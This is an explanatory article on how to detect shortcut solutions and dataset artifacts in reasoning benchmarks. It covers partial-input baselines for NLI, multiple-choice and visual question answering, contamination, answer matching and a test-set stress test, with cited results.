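# Detecting shortcut solutions in reasoning benchmarks with simple baselines and competing hypotheses

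## What a shortcut is and how a benchmark can reward one

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Many benchmarks are meant to test reasoning, so a system's accuracy, the share of items it gets right, should reflect how well it works out the answers. Researchers can infer reasoning ability from a high score only if the items offer no easier way to reach the same answers, but they often do.

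Some of the clearest cases come from natural language inference (NLI). Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the system must choose one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is definitely not true, and *neutral* if it might be true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example from SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 570,000 such pairs. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," and the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The right label is contradiction, because someone who sells sticks takes money for them.

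A system can also get this item right by spotting the word "not" and answering "contradiction", without reading the premise. This works in SNLI because the people who wrote the contradictions often did so by adding a negation. Comparing the two sentences is the *intended solution*, the method that the benchmark's designers want to measure. Answering from the word "not" is a *shortcut*, a way of getting benchmark answers right without using the ability under test. The word itself is a *surface feature*, a property that one can read off an item without solving it, such as a sentence's length or an option's position. The association between "not" and contradiction is an *artifact*, a regularity that predicts the answers and results from how the dataset was made.

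The shortcut in SNLI was unintentional. The dataset's makers showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked for one new sentence per label. Their instructions included a sample caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the model entailment and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the model neutral sentence. In the finished data, Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most strongly tied to entailment, and that purpose clauses were typical of neutral sentences. They think the sample primed the writers, which seems likely. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of such weaknesses by Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), uses the term "spurious correlations" and calls their exploitation the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body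 language.

The other common format is multiple choice, in which a question, or stem, comes with one correct option and several wrong ones, called distractors. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) discuss an item with the stem "The appropriate place to put this item is a recycling bin". The options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. With the stem hidden, a system could pick the soda can because it is the only drink on the list. It could also notice that the other three things are hard to dispose of, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. Balepur and colleagues treat only the first method as a damaging shortcut, because guessing the question still requires much of the knowledge that the item tests.

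Whether a solution counts as a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is for. In tests of visual understanding, *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a shortcut when a model gives a refrigerator's height from memorized appliance sizes. The model is using real knowledge, but the test is meant to measure visual understanding. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) concedes that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have clear expectations about it.

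### Chance and the majority class

An accuracy figure means little unless we know what a system with no ability could score. *Uniform chance* is the expected accuracy of picking at random, which is one in three for NLI's three labels and one in four for a question with four options. The *majority-class baseline* always gives the most common answer in the dataset. The two have the same accuracy when every label is equally frequent, as in the clinical NLI dataset that *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) examines, where both are 33.3%.

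Always giving a dataset's most common label can score far above uniform chance. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists this majority-class score for ten datasets. It is 34.3% on SNLI and 85.3% on ADD-1, a two-label dataset about adding or removing an adjective. On ADD-1, a system that ignores its input can therefore beat uniform chance by 35 points. The best published systems at the time scored 92.2% on ADD-1 and 89.3% on SNLI. Although the ADD-1 score is higher, that system had covered only 47% of the distance from the majority-class score to a perfect score, compared with 84% for the SNLI system.

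Numerical answers can be just as lopsided, even though the questions have no fixed options. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, Brown and colleagues found that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". A baseline that uses only answer frequencies within each question type scores 34.0% on the benchmark.

Always giving the most common answer is the crudest shortcut. A system that scores higher than this has shown only that it does more than repeat one answer, and it may be using another shortcut. For example, Poliak and colleagues beat this baseline on six of their ten datasets with a classifier that was not given the premise.

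### Why reading the items does not reveal artifacts

The bamboo-stick item is correctly labelled, and its "not" is used properly. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts don't make any particular example incorrect, but skew the distribution so that certain kinds of sentence are more common under each label. A careful reviewer could therefore approve every item and still pass a dataset full of artifacts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) observe that people judge examples one by one, while machine-learning models pick up patterns that recur across thousands of them.

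Finding an artifact therefore takes counting. Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word *w* in the hypothesis sentences and each label *l*, how often the label goes with the word:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

With three equally common labels, a word that carries no information about the answer should appear with each label about a third of the time (0.33). In SNLI, "nobody" occurred 52 times, always with the label contradiction (1.00). "Sleeping" occurred 108 times and went with contradiction at 0.88, likely because the captions mostly describe people doing things, and the quickest way to contradict an activity is to say the person is asleep. "Tall" reached 0.93 for neutral because a caption rarely establishes whether someone or something is tall. The same count gave much more even values on MPE, a dataset where people labelled ready-made sentence pairs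 instead of writing the hypotheses themselves. "Sitting", the most frequent word on MPE's contradiction list, had a value of 0.51.

A hypothesis's length can also be a clue to its label. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words or punctuation marks) are neutral, and that a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments. They also caution that even the words most strongly associated with a label are not very frequent. Many different words are clues, and each appears in few hypotheses, so a reader who knew to look for "nobody" would still miss most of the clues.

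Automatically constructed benchmarks contain artifacts too, not just those written by crowdworkers. CV-Bench, another vision benchmark, uses templates to generate questions about which object is closer to the camera. Brown and colleagues report that books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that NLI items written by language models also contain clues to the answer in the hypothesis sentence.

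### Three claims that need separate evidence

A count or a simple classifier can show that a dataset is solvable by a shortcut. Showing that a given model uses the shortcut requires evidence about that model. The claim that the model cannot reason is stronger still, since a model might have the ability and fail to use it where a simpler cue is enough. After finding an artifact, it is easy to slide from the first claim to the other two.

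Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine someone learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. The learner would have to rely on the giveaways if the teacher hid the rest of each example, but might still learn the task the right way if shown everything. To test whether a model does learn it the right way, they trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on SNLI and collected test items that a weak classifier got right, either from the hypothesis sentence alone or from counts of words and short phrases. Then they rewrote the premises so that the unchanged hypotheses needed different labels. In one item, they changed the premise from a girl walking an ox through a lush field to a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, which turned the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" from a contradiction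 into an entailment.

RoBERTa gave the new label on 76% to 90% of the rewritten items for five of the six possible label changes. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it did so on only 42%. So although a shortcut can solve much of SNLI, a model trained on it still mostly followed the premise. This does not show that models in general avoid shortcuts. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) ran the same kind of test on more tasks and datasets and found that reliance on the partial input varies with both.

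A model that does poorly without a shortcut may have been able to learn the missing skill from different training data. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests this with two versions of questions about short passages. In the shortcut version, only one name, date or place in the passage fits the question word, so "who" or "when" is enough to find the answer. In the harder version, several fit, and the model must recognize a paraphrase to choose among them. BiDAF, an older question-answering network, reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 69% on the harder questions when it trained only on harder questions, but 55% when 90% of its training questions were of the shortcut kind. The lower score describes one trained model and its data, and doesn't prove that such networks cannot learn to recognize paraphrases.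 RoBERTa and BiDAF are tiny compared with the systems of 2026 and their scores are out of date, but the distinctions between these claims apply to any model.

### Shortcuts are not contamination

A benchmark score can also mislead because of data contamination, which *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) defines as the inclusion of benchmark data in a model's training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) extends the term to paraphrases, translations and online discussions of benchmark items. A contaminated model can recall an answer, whereas a shortcut yields answers even to items that the model has never encountered in any form.

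Writing new test items solves contamination but not shortcuts, because new items produced by the same process carry the same artifacts. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions generated with VSI-Bench's templates from other scenes, so none of them were test items. The model's score on VSI-Bench without the video rose from 25.9 to 44.7. *Bad Genius* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Developers usually guard against shortcuts by holding some tasks back, but if the shortcut lies in the file names, the directory layout or the format of the feedback, the held-back tasks share it and this check won't detect it.

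Balepur and colleagues measured both contamination and shortcuts in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For contamination, a language model judged whether a web search had found the item. For shortcuts, they flagged an item if three language models, by majority vote, answered it from the options alone and the question they inferred did not match the real one. In TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, they found 47% of the items online and shortcuts in 6%. In SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, they found almost no items online and shortcuts in 23%. These figures are rough, since the automated judges agreed with human annotators on 82% of the shortcut cases and 71% of the contamination cases, and an item can be online without having entered any model's training data. Still, the differences are large enough to show that a benchmark can have either problem without much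 of the other.

### Two ways of finding out

One way to check whether a suspected shortcut works is to build a *targeted baseline*, a simple system designed to lack the tested ability. Some of these are *partial-input baselines*, which receive only part of each item, such as the options without the question (choices-only) or the question without the image (blind). A *strategy baseline* may use the whole item but applies one fixed rule to it. Lai and colleagues describe a passage on a student magazine in which "September 1876" is the only date, so the rule "answer a *when* question with a date" finds when the magazine first came out without understanding the surrounding sentence. Schlegel and colleagues mention systems that process every document separately and therefore cannot combine facts from several. If such a system does well on questions meant to require combining facts, those questions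 do not require it. To be evidence of a shortcut, a baseline's score must be well above both chance and the score from always choosing the majority class. Even then, it is primarily evidence about the dataset. Each baseline also tests only one suspected shortcut, and as Feng and colleagues observe, nobody can list every way in which a model might cheat.

The other approach examines the model and treats "it reasons" and "it uses the shortcut" as *competing hypotheses*, or rival explanations of the same score. Both predict a correct answer on most benchmark items, so adding more items of the same kind cannot decide between them. The researcher needs items on which they predict different results, such as an NLI pair whose hypothesis sentence contains "not" but is still entailed. "Competing hypotheses" is not the name of an established method; researchers mostly call such experiments names such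 as stress tests, challenge sets or out-of-distribution tests. In NLI, "hypothesis" has a separate meaning, the second sentence of an item, and a "hypothesis-only" baseline reads just that sentence.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the logic with a toy example. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three features were enough to classify these pictures perfectly: shape, the number of white pixels, and location. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but that result could not show which feature it used. When the experimenters changed the locations, its performance fell to random guessing, which showed that it had relied on location. Changing the sizes instead would have revealed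 a network that relied on counting white pixels.

The same authors recount a story about laboratory rats that seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the rats' apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared.

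## Baselines that see only part of the input

With a partial-input baseline, researchers remove the part of each item that the intended solution needs, whereas the experimenters in the maze story removed the shortcut. The researchers then count how many answers a system still gets right. If an NLI system that sees only the hypothesis does much better than guessing, something in the hypothesis sentences contains cues that predict the labels.

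### The procedure

Researchers choose the part of the input to keep, which might be the hypothesis sentence, the answer options or the question about a picture. They delete everything else from every training and test item. Then they train a new model on the stripped training items, with the original answers as labels, and measure its accuracy on the stripped test items. They compare that accuracy with the accuracy of guessing uniformly at random and of always choosing the most common class.

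The parts of the input removed from the test items need to be removed from the training items too. A model trained on whole items may do badly on partial ones simply because they differ from its training data. A new model trained only on hypothesis sentences will learn whatever regularities in them it can.

Comparing a baseline with chance takes some care, because items within one benchmark can differ in their number of options. *Video-Index* (2026), an audit of video benchmarks, found some whose declared number of options was wrong, so it computes chance from the options actually present. The size of the test set also matters. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a baseline that never reads the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data. It scored 28.09%, where guessing gives 25.04%. With 3,842 test questions,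 the 95% margin is about 1.6 points, so the gap is small but probably real.

Many recent studies don't train a baseline on the partial input. Instead, they delete part of each item and prompt a large language model to answer anyway. This is quicker, but while a trained baseline shows which regularities a system can learn from the dataset, a prompted model's score depends on its general knowledge, its ability to guess the missing part, and perhaps its memory of the items.

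### The best possible score from part of an item

Call the visible part of an item *x* and the right answer *y*. Suppose we knew, for every possible *x*, how often each answer goes with it. The best we could do is to give the most frequent answer for that *x*, which is right with probability max P(*y*|*x*). Averaged over items, the highest accuracy that anyone can expect from the visible part is

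$$\text{Acc}^{*} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{y} P(y \mid x)\right]$$

If *x* carries no information about the answer, this is just the majority-class score. With two equally frequent labels, A and B, it takes a more telling form. Write P_A(*x*) for the distribution of the visible part among items with label A, and P_B(*x*) for the same among items with label B. Then

$$\text{Acc}^{*} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\max\big(P_A(x),\,P_B(x)\big)$$

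The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the distance between them. Since each distribution sums to 1, the formula becomes

$$\text{Acc}^{*} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_A, P_B), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P_A,P_B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\left|P_A(x) - P_B(x)\right|$$

TV is the *total variation distance*, which is 0 when the visible part has the same distribution under both labels and 1 when no visible part occurs under both.

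For example, suppose a baseline's only input is whether the hypothesis contains a certain word, and the word occurs in 30% of the contradictions and 5% of the entailments. The total variation distance between the two classes is ½(|0.30 − 0.05| + |0.70 − 0.95|) = 0.25, so the best possible accuracy is 62.5% if the classes are equally common. The rule "contradiction if the word is there, otherwise entailment" reaches this accuracy because it is right on 30% of the contradictions and 95% of the entailments, which average 62.5%.

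The word is a strong clue, since 86% of the hypotheses that contain it are contradictions, but the overall score is modest because only 17.5% of the hypotheses contain it. A second word with the same frequencies, independent of the first within each label, would raise the best possible accuracy to 70.6%. A dataset like SNLI can therefore be easy to classify even though each telltale word is rare.

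Any trained classifier gives only a lower bound on this quantity. It assigns an answer to each *x*, and no rule for doing that is more accurate on average than always giving the most probable answer. A classifier can easily do worse, because it had too few training items or because its features don't capture the clue. This happened with DPR, a dataset about pronouns and one of the ten that Poliak and colleagues tested. In DPR, the premise might be "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis replaces "they" with either "dogs" or "people". A person could judge "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient" without the premise, but the classifier scored 49.95%, which is chance. A chance-level score therefore doesn't prove that the visible part is free of clues.

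The formula describes the process that produces the items, and a finished benchmark is only a sample from it. In most finished benchmarks each *x* occurs once, so a lookup table of the answers would be perfect without having found any regularity at all. That is why the classifier has to face items that it did not train on. (Where a benchmark has only a test set, researchers can split it and rotate the parts, which is called cross-validation.)

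### Inference without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues gave only the hypothesis sentences of SNLI to fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and two-word sequences. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the test items, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The same classifier scored lower on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that draws its premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres. It reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. Two other kinds of classifier did about as well, so the result does not depend on fastText.

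Most of the telltale words fit a simple strategy for writing a sentence with a required label. Like negations and words about sleeping, "cat" pointed to contradiction, probably because many of the captions describe dogs. "Some" and "at least" pointed to entailment, since it is safe to infer a vague number from an exact one. "Sad", "favorite" and "because" pointed to neutral, since they add details that the caption leaves open.

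Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into those the classifier got right, labelled *Easy*, and the rest, labelled *Hard*. They ran three then-strong NLI models, trained on whole items, on both groups. The best model scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with this, but an item with an obvious negation may also be easier to solve properly, and 72.7% is still about twice chance. The Hard part also has artifacts. Once the contradictions containing "no" are removed, the word occurs mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a clue to those labels.

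Poliak and colleagues ran the wider survey with InferSent, a neural network that normally turns the premise and hypothesis into vectors and compares them, but they gave it only the hypothesis. The table shows the resulting accuracies in per cent, next to those of the best systems published at the time, which were given both.

| Dataset | Origin of the items | Majority class | Hypothesis only | Best published |
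|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote the hypotheses | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI (matched development set) | people wrote the hypotheses | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| SPR | converted from another task | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| FN+ | converted from another task | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| DPR | converted from another task | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| SciTail | people labelled ready-made pairs | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
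| JOCI | people labelled ready-made pairs | 57.3 | 62.6 | none |
| ADD-1 | people labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| SICK | people labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| MPE | people labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |

The premise-blind classifier improves on the majority-class score by about 101% on SNLI and 57% on MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people were asked to write. The next largest relative gain is 32%, on SPR. The strangest result is also on SPR, where the classifier beat the best system that could read the premise. SPR asks whether the participants in an event have certain properties, with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient". A reader can judge these without the premise, just by knowing that experts are people and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues rightly hesitate to call this the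 same kind of flaw as a giveaway word, but such items still don't test inference from a premise.

In FN+, the grammar of a hypothesis can reveal its label. The dataset's makers produced false hypotheses by swapping a word for a bad paraphrase, which sometimes gave ungrammatical sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read samples of the hypotheses the classifier had labelled. Of those it correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect ungrammatical sentences, which a list of telltale words would not have revealed.

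A baseline that sees only one part of the input can't use clues that depend on how the two parts relate. In SNLI, for instance, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

Language models can write hypotheses that are easier to label without the premise than those written by crowdworkers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Grace Proebsting and Adam Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that the SNLI crowdworkers had received and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained a classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018, on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 72% on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

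The models' hypotheses were far more repetitive than people's. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 hypotheses, over a fifth of the contradictions it wrote. The models' hypotheses also had the same patterns as the crowdworkers'. A classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on human ones. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their sentences more, but filling a benchmark with unfiltered model output risks introducing similar shortcuts.

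### Questions without the picture

In visual question answering, a system answers a question about an image, so the obvious partial input is the question alone. A system can guess that a banana is yellow without seeing the image. Gururangan and colleagues cite three studies from 2016 and 2017 in which the leading systems exploited such biases in the answers.

Many questions in some medical image benchmarks can still be answered correctly without the image. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about brain scans, reports an image-free score for itself and for other medical image benchmarks. This score is the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the text alone or the accuracy of always giving the most common answer to each question template, whichever is higher. On MedBookVQA, a set of questions from medical textbooks, the score is 49.2%, where guessing gives 25%. To prevent this in its own questions,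 *NeuroQA* removed templates with one dominant answer, made "yes" and "no" equally common, spread the correct options evenly over the positions, and deleted the names of the source datasets. These changes lowered text-only accuracy to 44.6%, about five points above guessing.

Gemini was only prompted here, so regularities that a model could learn from training on such questions may remain. *MedQA-MM* (2026) trains two guessers, neither of which gets the image. One gets the answer options and some information about their source, and the other gets the question and the options. Comparing their scores helps to locate a leak. If the guesser without the question scores nearly as well as the one with it, rewriting the questions won't fix the benchmark.

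### Options without the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough recent use of the procedure in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They further trained (fine-tuned) Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to pick the correct option from the options alone. They used a benchmark's training set if it had one. Otherwise, they trained on a random half of the test set and tested on the other half.

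| Benchmark | Content | Chance | Options only | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | common misconceptions | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | plausible continuations of a situation | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | harder MMLU with ten options | 10% | 41% | 34% |
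| SuperGPQA | model-assisted expansion of a graduate-level test | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | questions about images | 10% | 51% | 46% |

The last column corrects for lucky guesses. These can raise accuracy above the fraction of items that one can solve without the question, although Chandak and colleagues call their accuracies lower bounds on that fraction. If a classifier knew the answer to a share *s* of the MMLU-Pro items and guessed among ten options on the rest, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/10 = 0.41, which makes *s* about 34%, still a large share of a benchmark that developers were quoting for their newest models.

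Models prompted without the question could answer up to 70% of HellaSwag. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected so that prompting without the question works much less well, but the fine-tuned classifier did better on it than on the original. Screening with a prompted model had removed the items that this model could guess but left regularities that a trained model can learn.

The results also suggest that model-written options make it easier to find the correct answer from partial input. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU's questions, increasing the number of options from four to ten. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but the classifier's accuracy rose slightly. The classifier scored 39% on MMLU itself and 61% on a version generated by YourBench, a tool that uses a language model to write both questions and options from a document.

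A plausible explanation is that the classifier can tell which options a language model wrote. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different language models write distractors that resemble one another and mostly differ from those that people write. If the classifier could rule out all six machine-written options in an MMLU-Pro item, it would only have to choose among the original four. It gets 39% on MMLU, where questions have four options, which is close to the 41% it reached on MMLU-Pro. However, MMLU-Pro also contains questions that aren't from MMLU, and the match may be a coincidence.

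Some of the clues are easy to spot. In one MMLU-Pro item about cell components, the correct option lists six structures, while the others list about three. Another item asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen expands reversibly at constant temperature. Nine options carry the unit J/K, and the tenth, "0", has no unit. Zero is correct because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, and the classifier chose it without seeing the question. Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model, saw the whole question but calculated the change for the gas alone, got 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest value on the list, which was wrong.

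Qwen3-4B was trained on a lot of web text before the fine-tuning, and that text may have included some of the test items. Splitting the data doesn't rule that out. Chandak and colleagues repeated the test with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model, and got similar accuracies on TruthfulQA v2, HellaSwag and MMLU, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for those three. On the ten-option benchmarks, DeBERTa failed to learn even its training items, so the check provides no evidence about memorization there. This failure also shows why a baseline's accuracy is only a lower bound on what shortcuts can achieve, since anyone who had tried only DeBERTa would have found nothing wrong with MMLU-Pro.

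A low result from a weak baseline needs the same caution. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) trained classifiers to tell correct answers from distractors using five surface statistics, such as the rate of rare words and the variation in sentence length. The better classifier ranked a random correct answer above a random distractor 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The five statistics evidently reveal little about which answers are correct in that dataset. But none of them reflects what the options mean, and a fine-tuned language model might find cues that they miss.

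### What a prompted model adds and leaves out

Chandak and colleagues also prompted Qwen3-4B with only the MMLU-Pro options, without fine-tuning it. It scored 23%, compared with 41% after fine-tuning, so prompting alone produced less than half the fine-tuned model's margin above chance.

A larger model can make up for not being trained to answer from the options alone. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, prompted 17 open models with only the options from six benchmarks. They left out chat models, which may have learned to refuse an input that contains no question. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 answered 48.8% of MMLU correctly this way, clearly more than Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier. On HellaSwag, InternLM 2.5 scored 74.9% without the question and 89.2% with it.

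Models often score highly when they see only the answer options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) cites earlier work by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger in which prompted models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 settings, and *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that reasoning models score higher still. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), three models saw only the options from WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, and all three chose correctly on the same 31.81% of questions. Three models guessing independently at random would all be right on fewer than 2%.

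The source of such scores is harder to determine. Cao and colleagues think it is mainly contamination, for three reasons. Shuffling the options hardly changed the scores, so a preference for certain positions is not the cause. Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions lowered Qwen2's MMLU score from 48.8% to 35.3%, which suggests that the models recognize the original set of four. Finally, training LLaMA 2 7B on the test items of 15 MMLU subjects raised its options-only accuracy from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others.

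The first point is convincing. The second has another explanation, since a model would also depend on which options appear together if it looked for the odd one out or guessed the question from the options, as with the soda can. The third shows that memorized items can produce high options-only scores, but not that they did so for the 17 models. The rise of nearly nine points on subjects outside the training data looks like a learned regularity. A prompted score mixes these sources. Attributing it to the dataset requires a trained baseline on fresh items or other evidence that the model had not seen the benchmark.

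### Free answers matched to a reference

Chandak and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should stop showing answer options if they leak information about the answer. In *answer matching*, the model under test gets only the question and writes its own answer, and a second language model checks whether that answer agrees with the reference answer. The second model only needs to recognize a paraphrase or a change of units, which doesn't require solving the problem.

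They tested the idea on the hardest problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose free-form answers a program can check exactly. They measured each grading method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when it judged answers without the reference. The multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had chosen the right option for a problem it could not solve without the options.

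No program can check the answers on MMLU-Pro or on GPQA-Diamond, a small set of graduate-level science questions, so two of the authors graded them by hand. The matchers agreed with the human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without the answer options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points across the models, to 60% for the best one. The ranking of the models also changed, so the format doesn't affect all models equally. The models date from early 2025, and the 60% figure is long out of date.

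Part of the drop in accuracy has causes other than shortcuts. With four options, random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right on average. The options also help in a legitimate way, because a result that isn't among them must be wrong. Chandak and colleagues saw models solve the problem first and try again when their result matched none of the options.

Answer matching has its own drawbacks. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options or have several defensible answers. Removing these left fewer than half of the items, with far fewer from law, psychology and history. The method also doesn't suit translation, proofs or code. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher. They advise also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching. *Gaming the Answer Matcher*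 (2026) tests whether manipulated answers can fool the matcher, including vague ones that name several possibilities.

Taking away the options also does nothing about clues in the question, or about lopsided answers like the many 2s in VSI-Bench.

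## Training a baseline on the test set and removing what it solves

A trained baseline needs training items, but most benchmarks for multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text, come with only a test set. Brown and colleagues therefore train a blind baseline on the test set itself. They call this the Test-set Stress-Test, and they admit that their slogan, "train on the test set", is a provocation. Benchmark designers are meant to run the stress test before release to evaluate the benchmark, whereas training a model on test items and then quoting its score would be cheating.

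Training on the test set can also expose artifacts that a separate training set would miss. The questions in a finished benchmark can be unbalanced even if the process that produced them is not, and reviewers can increase the imbalance when they remove bad items.

### The procedure and its scores

The designers divide the questions at random into five parts, called folds. They fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a language model that cannot process images, on the questions, options and right answers of four folds, then score it on the fifth. They do this five times, starting afresh and holding out a different fold each time, so every question is scored with a model that never trained on it. The procedure took about 36 minutes for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor.

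For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the right option. For a numerical question, it is a partial credit that grows as the model's answer gets closer to the right number. Brown and colleagues call this the question's *bias score*, *s*(*x*). The benchmark's score is the average over its *N* questions:

$$\text{TsT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x_i)$$

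A high average can have two sources. The model may have learned a regularity from the other four folds, or it may have been able to answer before the fine-tuning. To separate the two, Brown and colleagues also score the same model without fine-tuning, which gives *s*₀(*x*), and take the difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{TsT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s(x_i) - s_0(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of 0.85 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after. The question is easy to answer blind, and the model learned almost nothing about it from the test set. If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.80 instead, most of it comes from a pattern the model learned from the other questions.

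Fine-tuning also teaches a model the expected answer format, which can inflate the gain. On CV-Bench, the original model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave such answers the score expected from a random guess. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 points to about 18.4.

### What the stress test found

| Benchmark | Questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
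|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | spatial questions about videos, mostly from templates | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | counting, position and depth in images, from templates | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | image questions selected to require the image | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | general questions about videos | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | image questions that need specialist knowledge | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

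Brown and colleagues computed the gains before rounding. The two benchmarks built from templates have by far the largest gains. Some of the regularities in VSI-Bench could come from questions about the same scene ending up in different folds, but keeping each scene's questions in one fold only lowered the gain from 17.9 to 17.0.

On MMMU, fine-tuning made almost no difference to the average probability of a right answer. Counting right answers instead gives a gain of 5.4 points, still far below the gain on VSI-Bench. Yet GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer MMMU questions without the image mostly by using knowledge from pretraining, not patterns in the test set. The stress test cannot distinguish such knowledge from memorized test items, because a model acquires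 both before fine-tuning starts.

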